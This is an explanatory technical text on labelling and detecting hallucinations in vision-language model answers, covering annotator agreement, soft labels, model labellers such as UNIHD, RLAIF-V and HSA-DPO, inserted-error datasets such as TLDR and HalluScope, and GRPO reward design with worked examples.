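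Suppose two annotators each judge whether ten answers contain an error. They agree on "error" for seven answers and "clean" for one, and disagree about the other two. The observed disagreement, D_o, is 2/10, or 0.2. Of their 20 judgments, 16 are "error" and 4 are "clean". Two judgments drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19), so the expected disagreement, D_e, is 0.337 and α is 1 − 0.2/0.337, or 0.41.

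The balance of labels matters a great deal, as a second set of ten answers shows.

| | Both "error" | Both "clean" | Disagree | Raw agreement | α | Free-marginal α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 7 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Second set | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The free-marginal version assumes that each label is equally likely by chance. With two labels, D_e is always 0.5, and both sets score 0.60. Mickus and colleagues used this version for SHEEP to measure agreement on whether an answer contains a hallucination, because the error rate depends on how they selected the answers. They used the standard version for agreement on the type of error. On randomly sampled answers, the free-marginal value was 0.41, so two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time.

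Neither version measures whether annotators marked the same words. The span overlaps given earlier, which are average IoUs between pairs of annotators, do that.

### Soft labels

A dataset can keep annotators' disagreements instead of settling them. The SHROOM-Visions targets do this with soft labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each character. With three annotators, a character's soft label is 0 if none of them marked it, and 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00 if one, two or all three did. The SHEEP answer about a black sheep that does not exist, translated here from French, has all three nonzero values.

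| Passage | Annotators who marked it | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0.33 |
| black sheep | 3 | 1.00 |
| is | 2 | 0.67 |
| grazing on the grass. | 3 | 1.00 |
| You can see its | 2 | 0.67 |
| head lowered, | 3 | 1.00 |
| which indicates that | 2 | 0.67 |
| it is busy grazing | 3 | 1.00 |
| in the surrounding green lawn. | 1 | 0.33 |

All three annotators marked the words that carry the false claims. They differed on the connecting words and on the lawn.

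A detector can learn from these numbers directly. If q is the soft label and p is the detector's probability that a character is false, the cross-entropy loss is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals q. The detector therefore does best by predicting the share of annotators who would mark the character. Collecting such labels is expensive. For SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues recruited twelve annotators per language at about €15 an hour, and each processed about 1,250 answers in a month. The same number of judgments could have covered three times as many answers once each.

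A majority vote would be simpler but would discard most of the marks. Athar and colleagues report that 71.2% of the spans in the English training data have a soft label of 0.33, 20.7% have 0.67 and only 8.1% have 1.00. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, counted characters instead of spans and found that 80% to 86% of the marked characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators.

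### What a single mark means

A label of 0.33 can mean that one annotator spotted a real error that two others missed, that one annotator marked too much, or that the claim itself is debatable. A detector should respond differently to each case, but the label doesn't distinguish them.

Ehsan and colleagues found two recurring sources of disagreement among annotators. Some marked a false claim together with the correct details attached to it, while others marked only the claim. Annotators also disagreed about general knowledge that was correct but hard to verify, such as the location of a photograph. Gunjal and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about how much to mark from 2023, when two of the M-HalDetect researchers independently labelled the same ten images. When one attribute in a phrase was wrong, some people marked only the attribute and others marked the whole phrase. The researchers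 expected this to limit how accurate any judge trained on the data could appear.

Instructions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Under SHEEP's guidelines, annotators should mark only the fewest characters that need editing or deleting to make the answer correct, but one person still marked the entire black-sheep answer.

The scoring rule can reward marking too much. To compute IoU, Vázquez and colleagues count a character as false if at least one annotator marked it. If the annotators of the black-sheep answer were scored this way against their combined marks, the one who read the guidelines most carefully and marked four short spans would get the lowest IoU, 0.54. The one with two long spans would get 0.66, and the one who marked everything would get 1.00. The competition's correlation measure reduces this problem. It checks whether a detector gives higher probabilities to the characters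 that more annotators marked, so a detector scores better if it gives "black sheep" a higher probability than "the surrounding green lawn".

Detectors often fail to reproduce these gradations. Athar and colleagues prompted a 72-billion-parameter model, which assigned full confidence to 98.8% of the spans it marked. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the annotations, and it gave 93.9% of its spans the lowest value, 0.33. That is the most common value in the training data, so the smaller model may have learned how often annotators agree but not which spans they agree on.

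### Using models alongside annotators

Several models together can approximate the spread of human opinion better than one. Ehsan and colleagues combined five judges from four model families and gave the fine-tuned judges different training samples to make their errors less alike. The table shows the average number of annotators, out of three, who had marked a character, grouped by how many judges flagged it.

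| Judges that flagged the character | Average number of annotators who marked it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2.07 |

The number of annotators who marked a character rises steadily with the number of judges that flagged it. Keeping only characters that at least two judges had flagged gave the best overlap with the annotators' marks and put the team first in three of the competition's four languages. A committee of judges could also help direct annotators to passages that need a second opinion.

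The committee would be a poor replacement for the annotators, however. There were about 634,000 characters that no judge flagged. Annotators rarely marked these characters, but the group is so large that it contains about 45% of all their marks. Some of those marks are probably excessive, but others may cover errors that all five judges missed. People who reviewed only the passages flagged by the committee would never see those errors.

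Annotators agree more when they check a specific change made by a model. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a dataset for text-only models, a model edited outputs to insert errors. Two trained native speakers per language then compared each edited output with the original, without seeing which type of error the model had been asked to insert. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. The task was easier than marking an unedited answer about an image, because comparing the two texts shows where any error must be. The agreement therefore shows that people can verify a proposed error consistently, but not that they would have found it on their own.

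## Labels from other models, and how to check them

A model can label thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Researchers therefore often use the verdicts of one model, the labeller, to train another. The labeller's mistakes become part of the training data, so its method and error rate matter.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Usually, a language model splits the answer into single claims, a second model or a specialised tool checks each claim against the image, and a program maps the verdicts back to the text.

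For the earlier image of three red apples next to a tag that reads "£2 each", a model writes: "There are five red apples and a yellow banana. The tag reads £3 each. The scene is inviting."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are apples. | An object detector finds three | Supported | None |
| There are five apples. | The detector finds three | Contradicted | five |
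| The apples are red. | A vision-language model answers "yes" | Supported | None |
| There is a banana. | The detector finds none | Contradicted | a banana |
| The banana is yellow. | There is no banana | Contradicted | yellow |
| There is a tag. | The detector finds one | Supported | None |
| The tag reads "£3 each". | A text reader returns "£2 each" | Contradicted | £3 |

The last sentence is an opinion, so it yields no claim. The program labels a sentence false if any of its claims fails, as happens with the first two sentences here. Word labels require comparing claims. The first two claims differ only in the word "five", and only the second fails, so the error must be "five" rather than "apples".

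The instructions for splitting an answer into claims settle some of the borderline cases. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) instructs the model to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with the things they refer to, leave out opinions and remove hedges, so "There might be a banana" becomes "There is a banana". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which covers only text, has the model copy claims word for word so that it cannot silently correct them. Copied claims are also easy to find again in the answer, but they keep their pronouns. A program can replace the pronouns and still find each claim if it stores the rewritten claim with the position of the original words.

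Some labellers sort claims into three groups. A prompt in *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), for example, separates claims the image supports, claims it contradicts and claims for which it gives too little evidence. Datasets differ on whether the last group counts as hallucination, so keeping it separate lets developers decide later how to treat it.

### UNIHD and MHaluBench

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UNIHD, a system that chooses tools to check each claim. A vision-language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4V or Google's Gemini, first writes a query for every tool that might help. For a claim about an athlete's uniform, it sends the words "athlete" and "uniform" to the object detector Grounding DINO, and writes and answers its own question about the uniform's colour. A text reader is used for signs, and a web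 search for outside knowledge. The model then receives the image and all the evidence, and gives a verdict and a reason for each claim.

To test it, the researchers made MHaluBench, which has 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 pictures generated from text. Three annotators labelled the claims, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82. The scores below are for the captions and answers. They are macro F1, the average of the F1 for false claims and the F1 for correct ones.

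| Method | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.0 | 62.3 |
| Model with two worked examples in the prompt | 79.1 | 74.7 |
| UNIHD | 81.6 | 77.4 |

The worked examples raised the scores more than the tools did when added afterwards. All methods received claims that had already been split, so the scores don't reflect splitting errors.

### FaithScore and FGAIF

Claim checks can also measure how faithful a model's answers are. FaithScore, a metric from 2023, is the share of an answer's claims that agree with the image, which is 3/7 for the apple answer. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, point out that such a metric measures only precision, so it may favour models that write little. In their comparison, InstructBLIP scored 93.6 and LLaVA 88.9, but InstructBLIP's answers were about a fifth as long.

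FGAIF turns claim checks into training data for three reward models, one each for object existence, attributes and relations. ChatGPT splits each part of a sentence into claims of these types, and LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, checks every claim. For each type, the part is labeled 1 if any claim is false, 0 if all are true, and 2 if it contains no claim of that type. "There are five red apples and a yellow banana" would get 1 for existence because the claim that there is a banana is false, 1 for attributes because "five" and "yellow" are false, and 2 for relations.

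Each reward model predicts its own label at the last token of each part. Its loss is the average cross-entropy over the n parts of the answer:

L = [CE(f₁, f̂₁) + … + CE(fₙ, f̂ₙ)] / n

where f is the label from LLaVA-1.5 and f̂ is the prediction. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward at the end of each part:

reward = −(w_o r_o + w_a r_a + w_r r_r)

The r terms are the outputs of the three reward models, and the weights w set how much each type of error counts. The policy therefore learns roughly where in the answer its errors are.

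Jing and Du trained the reward models on answers about 3,500 photographs. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 difficult questions, the policy hallucinated in 36% of its answers, compared with 76% for the original LLaVA model and 60% for a policy trained with a single reward model that scored whole answers. The single reward model neither separated error types nor scored each part of an answer, so the comparison with it cannot show which of these two differences helped.

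Jing and Du use LLaVA-1.5 as the labeller, although it hallucinates too. They argue that it makes fewer mistakes when it gives a short verdict on one claim than when it writes a long description. They tested this only indirectly, through the performance of the trained policy, and did not compare the labels with human ones.

### RLAIF-V: counting rejected claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for that argument in *RLAIF-V*. They turn each claim in an answer into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and reject the claim if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, and two answers with different scores form a preference pair.

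People then judged whether the preferred answer in each pair was at least as good as the other.

| How the labeller scored the answers | People agreed |
|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 96.7% |
| Number of rejected claims, with a smaller labeller | 90.0% |
| Share of claims rejected | 83.3% |
| One overall score for the answer | 66.7% |

Each of these percentages is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the samples may have been as small as 30 pairs. The gap between the first and last rows is still large, and training on the two kinds of labels also gave very different results. Object HalBench measures the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image. That share was 54.5% before training, 53.1% after training on overall scores, and 20.6% after training on claim counts.

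Dividing by the number of claims probably does worse because easy true claims dilute the false ones, as in M-HalDetect's averaged score. A plain count of false claims favours shorter answers, which have fewer chances to be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differed by less than one word. Counting also gives some errors extra weight. The invented banana in the apple answer counts as two false claims because the model also gave it a colour.

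The labeller doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, labelled its own answers, and training on those labels lowered the share of its answers that contained hallucinations from 52.7% to 35.6%, according to human judges.

### HSA-DPO: from a labelled set to a detector

Checking every claim with a large commercial model is expensive. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such models only for a first set of labels. Their method, HSA-DPO, has four stages.

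1. GPT-4 and GPT-4V label the sentences of sampled answers with an error type, a reason and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). For image descriptions, GPT-4 does not process the image. It compares the text with human annotations of the objects in it, taken from the Visual Genome dataset.
2. An open vision-language model learns to write the same labels. It trains on 1.2 correct examples for every hallucinated one, the best of several ratios that the researchers tried.
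3. The trained detector marks errors in new answers, and LLaVA rewrites the answers accordingly. Each original and its rewrite form a preference pair.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with a version of DPO that takes severity into account.

By the researchers' estimate, 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 for labels from GPT-4V and $4,800 for labels from people.

The loss in the last stage is

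−log σ(β [log (π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − S × log (π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

where y_w is the rewrite, y_l is the original and S is the average severity over all the original's sentences. Ordinary DPO has S = 1. An answer with one major error in five sentences has S = 3/5, so its errors count for less than in ordinary DPO. With four major errors, S would be 12/5.

Detecting the errors reduced hallucination much more than weighting them by severity did. On Object HalBench, 46.3% of the original LLaVA-1.5 model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. That fell to 5.3% after training with the full method and to 6.7% without severity weighting, but only to 42.1% when LLaVA rewrote the answers without the detector's marks.

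The detector scored 85.5 on the claims of MHaluBench, above UNIHD's 81.6. On a second test set, which the researchers labelled by hand, it also did better than GPT-4V, which had supplied some of its training labels. GPT-4V found 98.7% of the false segments, but only 59.7% of its flags were right. These figures and its accuracy of 63.3% imply that it flagged about 78% of the correct segments. It had wrongly flagged only 22% of correct claims on MHaluBench, with two examples in the prompt in both tests, so a labeller's error rates on one dataset are a poor guide to its error rates on another.

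### OmniHallu: several models vote

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor to UNIHD, replaces the single checking model with a panel. GPT-4.1 splits the answer, Grounding DINO checks whether objects exist, and three vision-language models vote on attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then makes the final decision based on the votes and the evidence.

On answers about images, OmniHallu reached a macro F1 of 83.0, compared with 78.9 for UNIHD running on GPT-4.1. But with GPT-4.1 making the final decisions, OmniHallu scored 78.4, so its improvement over UNIHD on these answers seems to come from the stronger final model, not from the panel. Removing splitting lowered OmniHallu's score by 7.9 points, and removing voting lowered it by 5.3.

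Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to handle the easy claims and pass the rest to the panel. The panel then processed only 34% of the samples, and the cost per answer fell from about $0.12 to $0.05.

Their test set is probably easier than real use because it leaves out the most debatable claims. Three annotators checked each item, and the researchers dropped the 24.3% of items on which the annotators disagreed.

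### How many flags are right

A labeller can have low error rates and still produce many wrong labels, because most words are correct. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of correct words that the labeller leaves alone. If a share p of the words is false, the precision of the flags is

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose 80 of 1,000 words are false (8%), and the labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 64 of the false words and 46 of the 920 correct ones, so only 58% of its flags are right.

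A second labeller with the same error rates can help. If the two err independently, they both flag a false word with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both flag a correct word with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

| Rule | False words flagged | Correct words flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 64 | 46 | 58% | 80% |
| Both must flag the word | 51.2 | 2.3 | 96% | 64% |
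| Either may flag the word | 76.8 | 89.7 | 46% | 96% |

Requiring agreement makes the flags much more accurate but leaves 29 false words unflagged instead of 16. A judge trained on these words as correct examples learns to miss such errors.

The proportion of a labeller's flags that are right depends on how many of the claims are false, as well as on the labeller's quality. UNIHD with GPT-4V flagged 85.3% of the false claims in MHaluBench's captions and answers and left 77.7% of the correct ones unflagged. About 55% of those claims were false, so 83% of its flags were right. If only 8% of the claims were false, the same error rates would make just 25% of its flags right.

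### When labellers share errors

The 96% precision depends on the labellers making errors independently, so that the second repeats only 5% of the first one's 46 false alarms, or 2.3 words. If it repeated half of them, both would flag 23 correct words, and precision would fall to 69%, assuming they still agreed on 51.2 false words. Two identical labellers would be no better than one, because they would agree on everything.

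Models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They learn from similar texts, so they make similar predictions about what usually appears next to apples. Small or half-hidden objects are hard for all of them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes feedback from models as "low-noise, high-bias", meaning that it is consistent but can be consistently wrong. Collecting more votes reduces random errors but does not remove a bias that all the models share.

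The procedure can also add errors that all the labellers share. The labellers in a panel usually receive the same list of claims, so none of them can check a claim that the splitting model left out. For images, GPT-4.1's lists covered 96% of the claims that people had listed for comparison. Three of the four models that wrote OmniHallu's answers about images were also on its panel, so they sometimes voted on their own mistakes. A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote cannot correct an error that all the experts share.

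Labellers that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes, so an object detector and a vision-language model are a better combination than two versions of the same vision-language model. Human annotations of the image, like those that GPT-4 received for HSA-DPO, are better still where they exist.

### Checking the labels

People can measure a labeller's errors by auditing separate random samples of flagged and unflagged words. With 200 flagged words, the estimate of precision has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Estimating missed errors requires a larger sample. In the example with one labeller, 16 of the 890 unflagged words are false, so a sample of 200 would contain only about four errors. Words from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, which makes both estimates less precise unless the words come from many different images. Auditors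 should judge each word before they see the labeller's verdict, since otherwise they may just accept it.

An audit that samples only flagged passages would have the same blind spot as the preselection for SHEEP. The audit can also test whether the two labellers make errors independently. If the second labeller flags 5% of correct words overall but half of the first one's false alarms, the two share errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

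People can then focus on the words on which the labellers disagree. Two independent labellers disagree on 113 of the 1,000 words, and about 26 of those are false. If the reviewers judge all 113 correctly, recall rises to 96% and precision to 97%. Shi and colleagues similarly combined two models with human review for HalluWord. If nobody can review the disagreements, leaving these words out of the training loss is safer than treating them as correct. Neither approach finds errors that the labellers share, so the random audit is still necessary.

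Consistency filters are cheaper because they need no people. A program can query the labeller with two wordings of the same question and discard the claim if the answers differ. It can also compare verdicts on related claims. For example, a labeller might reject "There is a banana" but accept "The banana is yellow" because bananas are usually yellow, and at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. These filters miss mistakes that the labeller makes consistently.

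Another kind of filter uses new models to check finished preference pairs. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) applied this to the 8,386 pairs released with HSA-DPO. Two small commercial models judged whether each rewrite was a clear improvement, and one approval was enough to keep a pair. They rejected 568 pairs (7%), or 1,254 (15%) when the prompt included two worked examples. LLaVA tried to repair the rejected rewrites, and a third model checked the results.

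| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 53.0% |
| All released pairs | 8,386 | 38.0% |
| Filtered and repaired, no examples in the prompt | 8,062 | 36.0% |
| Filtered and repaired, two examples in the prompt | 7,874 | 40.3% |

Of the three trained models, the one that used the stricter filter performed worst. But the filtered runs also used a different loss, and each model was trained only once, so the differences are weak evidence about the effect of filtering. No one checked a sample of the pairs by hand, so it is unknown which prompt gave more accurate verdicts. Checking a few hundred pairs could have shown this.

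### Keeping each image on one side of the split

Developers train a judge on one part of the data and test it on another. A dataset often has several answers about the same image, and splitting the answers at random can put some of them in each part. The judge could then learn in training that a certain photograph contains no banana, and get credit in the test for having memorized it. All answers about one image should therefore go in the same part.

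Kulakov and colleagues split the data by hashing each image's name, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for that name. They scale the number to lie between 0 and 1 and reserve images with numbers below 0.1 for development. All answers about an image therefore fall in the same split, even those added later. The SHROOM-Visions data also reuse images across languages, so the team removed any training item whose image appeared in an evaluation item in another language.

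They did not apply the rule to their classifier for error types, which used a random split by span that could make its validation scores too high. A hash of the name also fails if the same photograph has two names, which can happen when developers combine datasets that share many photographs, such as MSCOCO and Visual Genome. Comparing the image files finds exact copies, but finding resized or cropped versions requires comparing what the images show.

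The test set also needs labels from people. If the same model labelled both the training and test sets, a judge that had learned that model's mistakes would score higher for repeating them.

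## Inserting errors into correct text

A person or model labeling an answer must first find its errors. Inserting errors into correct text avoids this step. A program or a model takes a correct text, such as "There are three red apples on the table", changes "three" to "five", and records which word it changed and what kind of error this creates. A model can therefore label errors that it could not have found itself.

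Insertion also makes rare errors easy to produce. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, used a language model to produce about 98,000 captions that misstate written text and 86,000 that misstate counts, two classes of error that stayed scarce in SHEEP even after targeted sampling. Each original and its edited version form a pair that differs only slightly, and researchers call the false version a hard negative.

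### How TLDR turns edits into labels

TLDR stands for "token-level detective reward". Fu and colleagues built its training data in four steps.

1. They collected correct texts: 1.18 million question-answer pairs from Visual Genome and about 15,000 long captions from DOCCI, a set of images that people had described in detail. To get more captions, Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, merged the question-answer pairs about each Visual Genome image into a paragraph.
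2. Llama made one or two small changes to each text. For captions, it followed separate instructions for eight kinds of error. It received only the text, not the image.
3. Further prompts checked the results. A caption had to differ in meaning from the original, and in the way requested. For short answers, Fu and colleagues had a model compare the new answer with a description of the image and discarded it if it was still valid.
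4. A program compared each new text with its original. It labelled a token 1 (good) if the same token appeared near that position in the original, and 0 (bad) if not. All tokens in the originals got a 1.

Position matters when an edit swaps two properties. If "a red apple and a blue book" becomes "a blue apple and a red book", both colours occur in the original, but the edit puts them in the wrong places.

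### Training the token-level judge

The judge starts from a vision-language model, either PaliGemma (3 billion parameters) or Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion). Like Gunjal and colleagues, Fu and colleagues gave it a new final layer in place of the one that predicts words. For PaliGemma, this layer has just 2,049 parameters. It converts the model's internal vector for each token into a probability that the token is good:

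p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector, w and b are learned, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the cross-entropy at every token of the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained a judge on the same data with one label per answer and a loss only at the last token.

Token accuracy was 98.6% with PaliGemma, but a judge that never flags anything would also score above 95%. Average precision on the bad tokens is a better measure, which is high if the judge ranks them as more suspicious than the good ones. Average precision was 41.3% for PaliGemma and 45.7% for Llama, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o, which received only a prompt.

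Fu and colleagues classified a whole caption as bad if any token in it was flagged. The table shows how often the PaliGemma judges were correct about whole captions. Guessing would give 50%. The examples are invented.

| Kind of edit | Example | Edited captions | Token labels | One label per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "apples" → "pears" | 85,946 | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Swapped properties | "red apple, blue book" → "blue apple, red book" | 72,780 | 90.6% | 88.1% |
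| Negation | "is on the table" → "is not on the table" | 69,997 | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Property | "red" → "green" | 100,177 | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Written text | "£2 each" → "£3 each" | 97,530 | 86.5% | 82.6% |
| Small object | "a tiny sticker" → "two tiny stickers" | 92,135 | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Count | "three" → "five" | 85,647 | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Position | "on the table" → "under the table" | 54,092 | 60.2% | 74.1% |
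| All | | 658,304 | 83.1% | 81.1% |

Token labels helped most with objects and hurt most with positions. Fu and colleagues suspect that the rule for combining token predictions caused the harm, because one wrongly flagged token is enough to reject the whole caption. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct tokens, independently of one another, would reject 39% of correct 100-token captions. Positions also had the fewest training examples, because they were the hardest for Llama to edit and not every caption mentions one.

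### Using the marks for correction

Fu and colleagues tested whether the marks help a model fix its own errors. GPT-4V described 800 images, and TLDR flagged 25 of the descriptions. When the prompt listed the flagged words, GPT-4V changed 21 descriptions, and people rated 12 of these as better, 7 as equal and 2 as worse. When the prompt only asked for corrections, GPT-4V changed 15, of which 2 were better, 11 equal and 2 worse. Across GPT-4V and two other models, listing the words improved 27 of 60 flagged descriptions, compared with 8 without the list. The test covers only descriptions that TLDR flagged, so it doesn't measure how many errors remained in the others.

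People also corrected machine-written captions faster when TLDR highlighted suspect words. Three annotators averaged 32.8 seconds per caption with the highlights, compared with 110.7 seconds without them. They timed themselves and worked on different captions in the two conditions. Fu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the corrections, so some of the time saved could have come from annotators checking only the highlighted words and missing errors elsewhere.

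Training the judge also affected the underlying model's own answers. When Fu and colleagues put the original word-predicting layer back and kept a quarter of the weight changes, accuracy on a counting test rose from 55.0% to 67.5% for Llama and from 69.2% to 71.7% for PaliGemma. When they kept all the changes, PaliGemma's accuracy fell to 12.5%, so a model fully trained as a judge may no longer be usable for writing answers.

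### HalLoc: choosing the error before the text

TLDR's editor generates a false detail while editing the text. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) separates these steps by first building a database of 159,612 questions about images, each with a false answer, and then inserting those answers into texts about the same images.

The false answers came from several sources meant to imitate real hallucinations. Some borrowed a property from another object in the image, such as "glass" for a shelf near a glass window. Others named things that often occur together. GPT-4 chose among these candidates. Park and colleagues also used wrong options from the original question set and actual mistakes by LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They accepted such a mistake only if three models agreed that the image did not support it. Two of the three were larger versions of the models that made the mistakes, so this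 check would have excluded errors that a larger version shared with the smaller one.

To insert a false answer, GPT-4 looked for a passage in the correct text that answered the same question and replaced the true answer with the false one. If it found no such passage, it wrote a new phrase and chose a place for it. GPT-4 then checked the result, with up to three attempts per question. Insertion failed more often for errors about relationships between objects than for other errors, and the captions contain only 9,192 relationship errors, compared with 24,037 object errors.

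HalLoc has 155,953 samples in three parts.

| Part | Samples | Average length | Share of words that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 55,854 | 1 word | 91% |
| Single statements | 60,862 | 7 words | 28% |
| Captions | 39,237 | 58 words | 5% |

The parts test very different abilities. A judge that flagged every word would get an F1 of about 0.95 on the short answers and 0.09 on the captions. The labelling rule also matters, because HalLoc marks both the property and the object when a property is wrong. If the apples are red, both words in "green apples" count as false.

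### MHALO: four existing sources

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *MHALO*, a benchmark of 2,000 samples, by taking 500 from each of four existing datasets. M-HalDetect and RLHF-V supply answers in which models had hallucinated. The other two, Geo170K and MathV360K, contain mathematical problems with images, so MHALO can test for faulty logic and calculation as well as misperception.

### HalluScope: inserting and marking

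In HalluScope, Jin and colleagues combined inserted errors with errors that models had made themselves. For six of the eight source datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, wrote an answer with its reasoning, and a model compared the result with the known answer. If Qwen's answer was correct, Gemini 3 Pro inserted errors of three to five types. If it was wrong, Gemini marked the false passages and named the type of each error. The other two datasets, M-HalDetect and RLHF-V, already contained hallucinated answers, so Gemini only marked the existing errors.

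| Kind of task | Source datasets | Answers with inserted errors | Answers with marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General perception | MMBench, MMStar | 4,577 | 1,097 |
| Mathematics | MathV360K, Geo170K | 7,283 | 2,679 |
| Reading text | OCRBench | 691 | 101 |
| Spatial reasoning | RealWorldQA | 326 | 170 |
| Known hallucinations | M-HalDetect, RLHF-V | 0 | 10,742 |
| Total | | 12,877 | 14,789 |

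More than half of the training answers contain native errors, but 73% of those come from the two older datasets. Only 4,047 are new mistakes by Qwen3-VL, and two-thirds of these concern mathematics. The training data therefore contain few native errors from a current model on ordinary photographs.

The samples then went through three filters. The first converted type names to the twelve standard ones and discarded samples with names it could not match. In the second, a model rated each sample's clarity, fluency and coherence from 1 to 5, and samples that scored below 4 on any of these were removed. The third checked the format and used a model to verify that each marked passage was a plausible error and that the surrounding text still made sense. This left 28,399 samples, 733 of them for testing.

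### The reward for a good set of marks

Jin and colleagues first used supervised training to teach judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to copy an answer and put tags around its errors. They then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate tags.

The detection reward is a product of two factors:

r_det = (sum of matched overlaps / m) × exp(−(n − m)² / m)

where m is the number of true spans and n the number of marked ones. A matching algorithm pairs marked spans with true ones so that the total overlap, measured as IoU, is as large as possible. The second factor is the penalty, described earlier, for marking too many or too few spans.

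In "There are five apples and a banana", the true spans are "five" and "a banana", so m = 2. Suppose the judge marks "five", "apples" and "banana" separately, so n = 3. The overlap is 1 for "five" and 0.5 for "banana", because the judge missed the "a". The reward is

(1 + 0.5) / 2 × exp(−1/2) = 0.75 × 0.607 ≈ 0.45

Without the mark on "apples", it would be 0.75. An extra mark lowers the reward more when there are few true errors, multiplying it by 0.37 if there is one true span but by 0.82 if there are five.

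A second reward, r_cls, counts the same overlaps, but only where the judge also named the right error type. The total reward is 0.7 × r_det + 0.3 × r_cls, or zero if the tags are malformed. If the judge labeled "five" a number error but gave "banana" the wrong type, r_cls would be 0.5 and the total 0.47.

### Group relative policy optimization

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training example, the model writes a group of outputs, and a reward function scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

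advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Many other reinforcement-learning methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

Jin and colleagues used groups of five. Suppose five attempts to mark the same answer receive rewards of 0.20, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages are −1.65, −0.28, 0, 0.55 and 1.38. The model learns most from the best and worst attempts. If all five had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the example about which marks are better. As in RLHF, a small penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

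### HalluScope's results

The table shows F1 scores on MHALO, with partial credit for marks that partly overlap a true span.

| Judge | RLHF-V | M-HalDetect | Geo170K | MathV360K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 40.3 | 18.6 | 37.4 | 51.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7 | 48.4 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.2 | 45.3 | 64.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
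| HalluScope-8B | 55.2 | 47.2 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 64.0 |

HalluScope-8B scored higher on average on MHALO than Gemini 3 Pro, the much larger model that had labelled its training data. This is possible because Gemini either inserted the errors itself or had the correct answer to compare with when it made the labels, whereas on MHALO it had to find the errors unaided. HalluScope-8B's advantage is large on mathematics and small on descriptions of photographs, where Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on one of the two sets.

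HalluScope's training sources include all four MHALO sources. Jin and colleagues removed duplicate images, questions and answers, but the test still resembles the training data more closely than a dataset from other sources would.

They also tested whether the judge's feedback helps other models correct themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B answered the 733 test questions and then revised its answers over four rounds.

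| Feedback in each round | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 68.8% |
| "Incorrect, try again" | 76.8% |
| Marked passages and instructions for correcting them | 77.6% |
| The same, with error types | 79.4% |
| Explanations of what is wrong, why, and how to fix it | 81.2% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came without any diagnosis. A model told that its multiple-choice answer was wrong can sometimes get the question right just by picking another option. The explanations added 4.4 points, or 32 questions.

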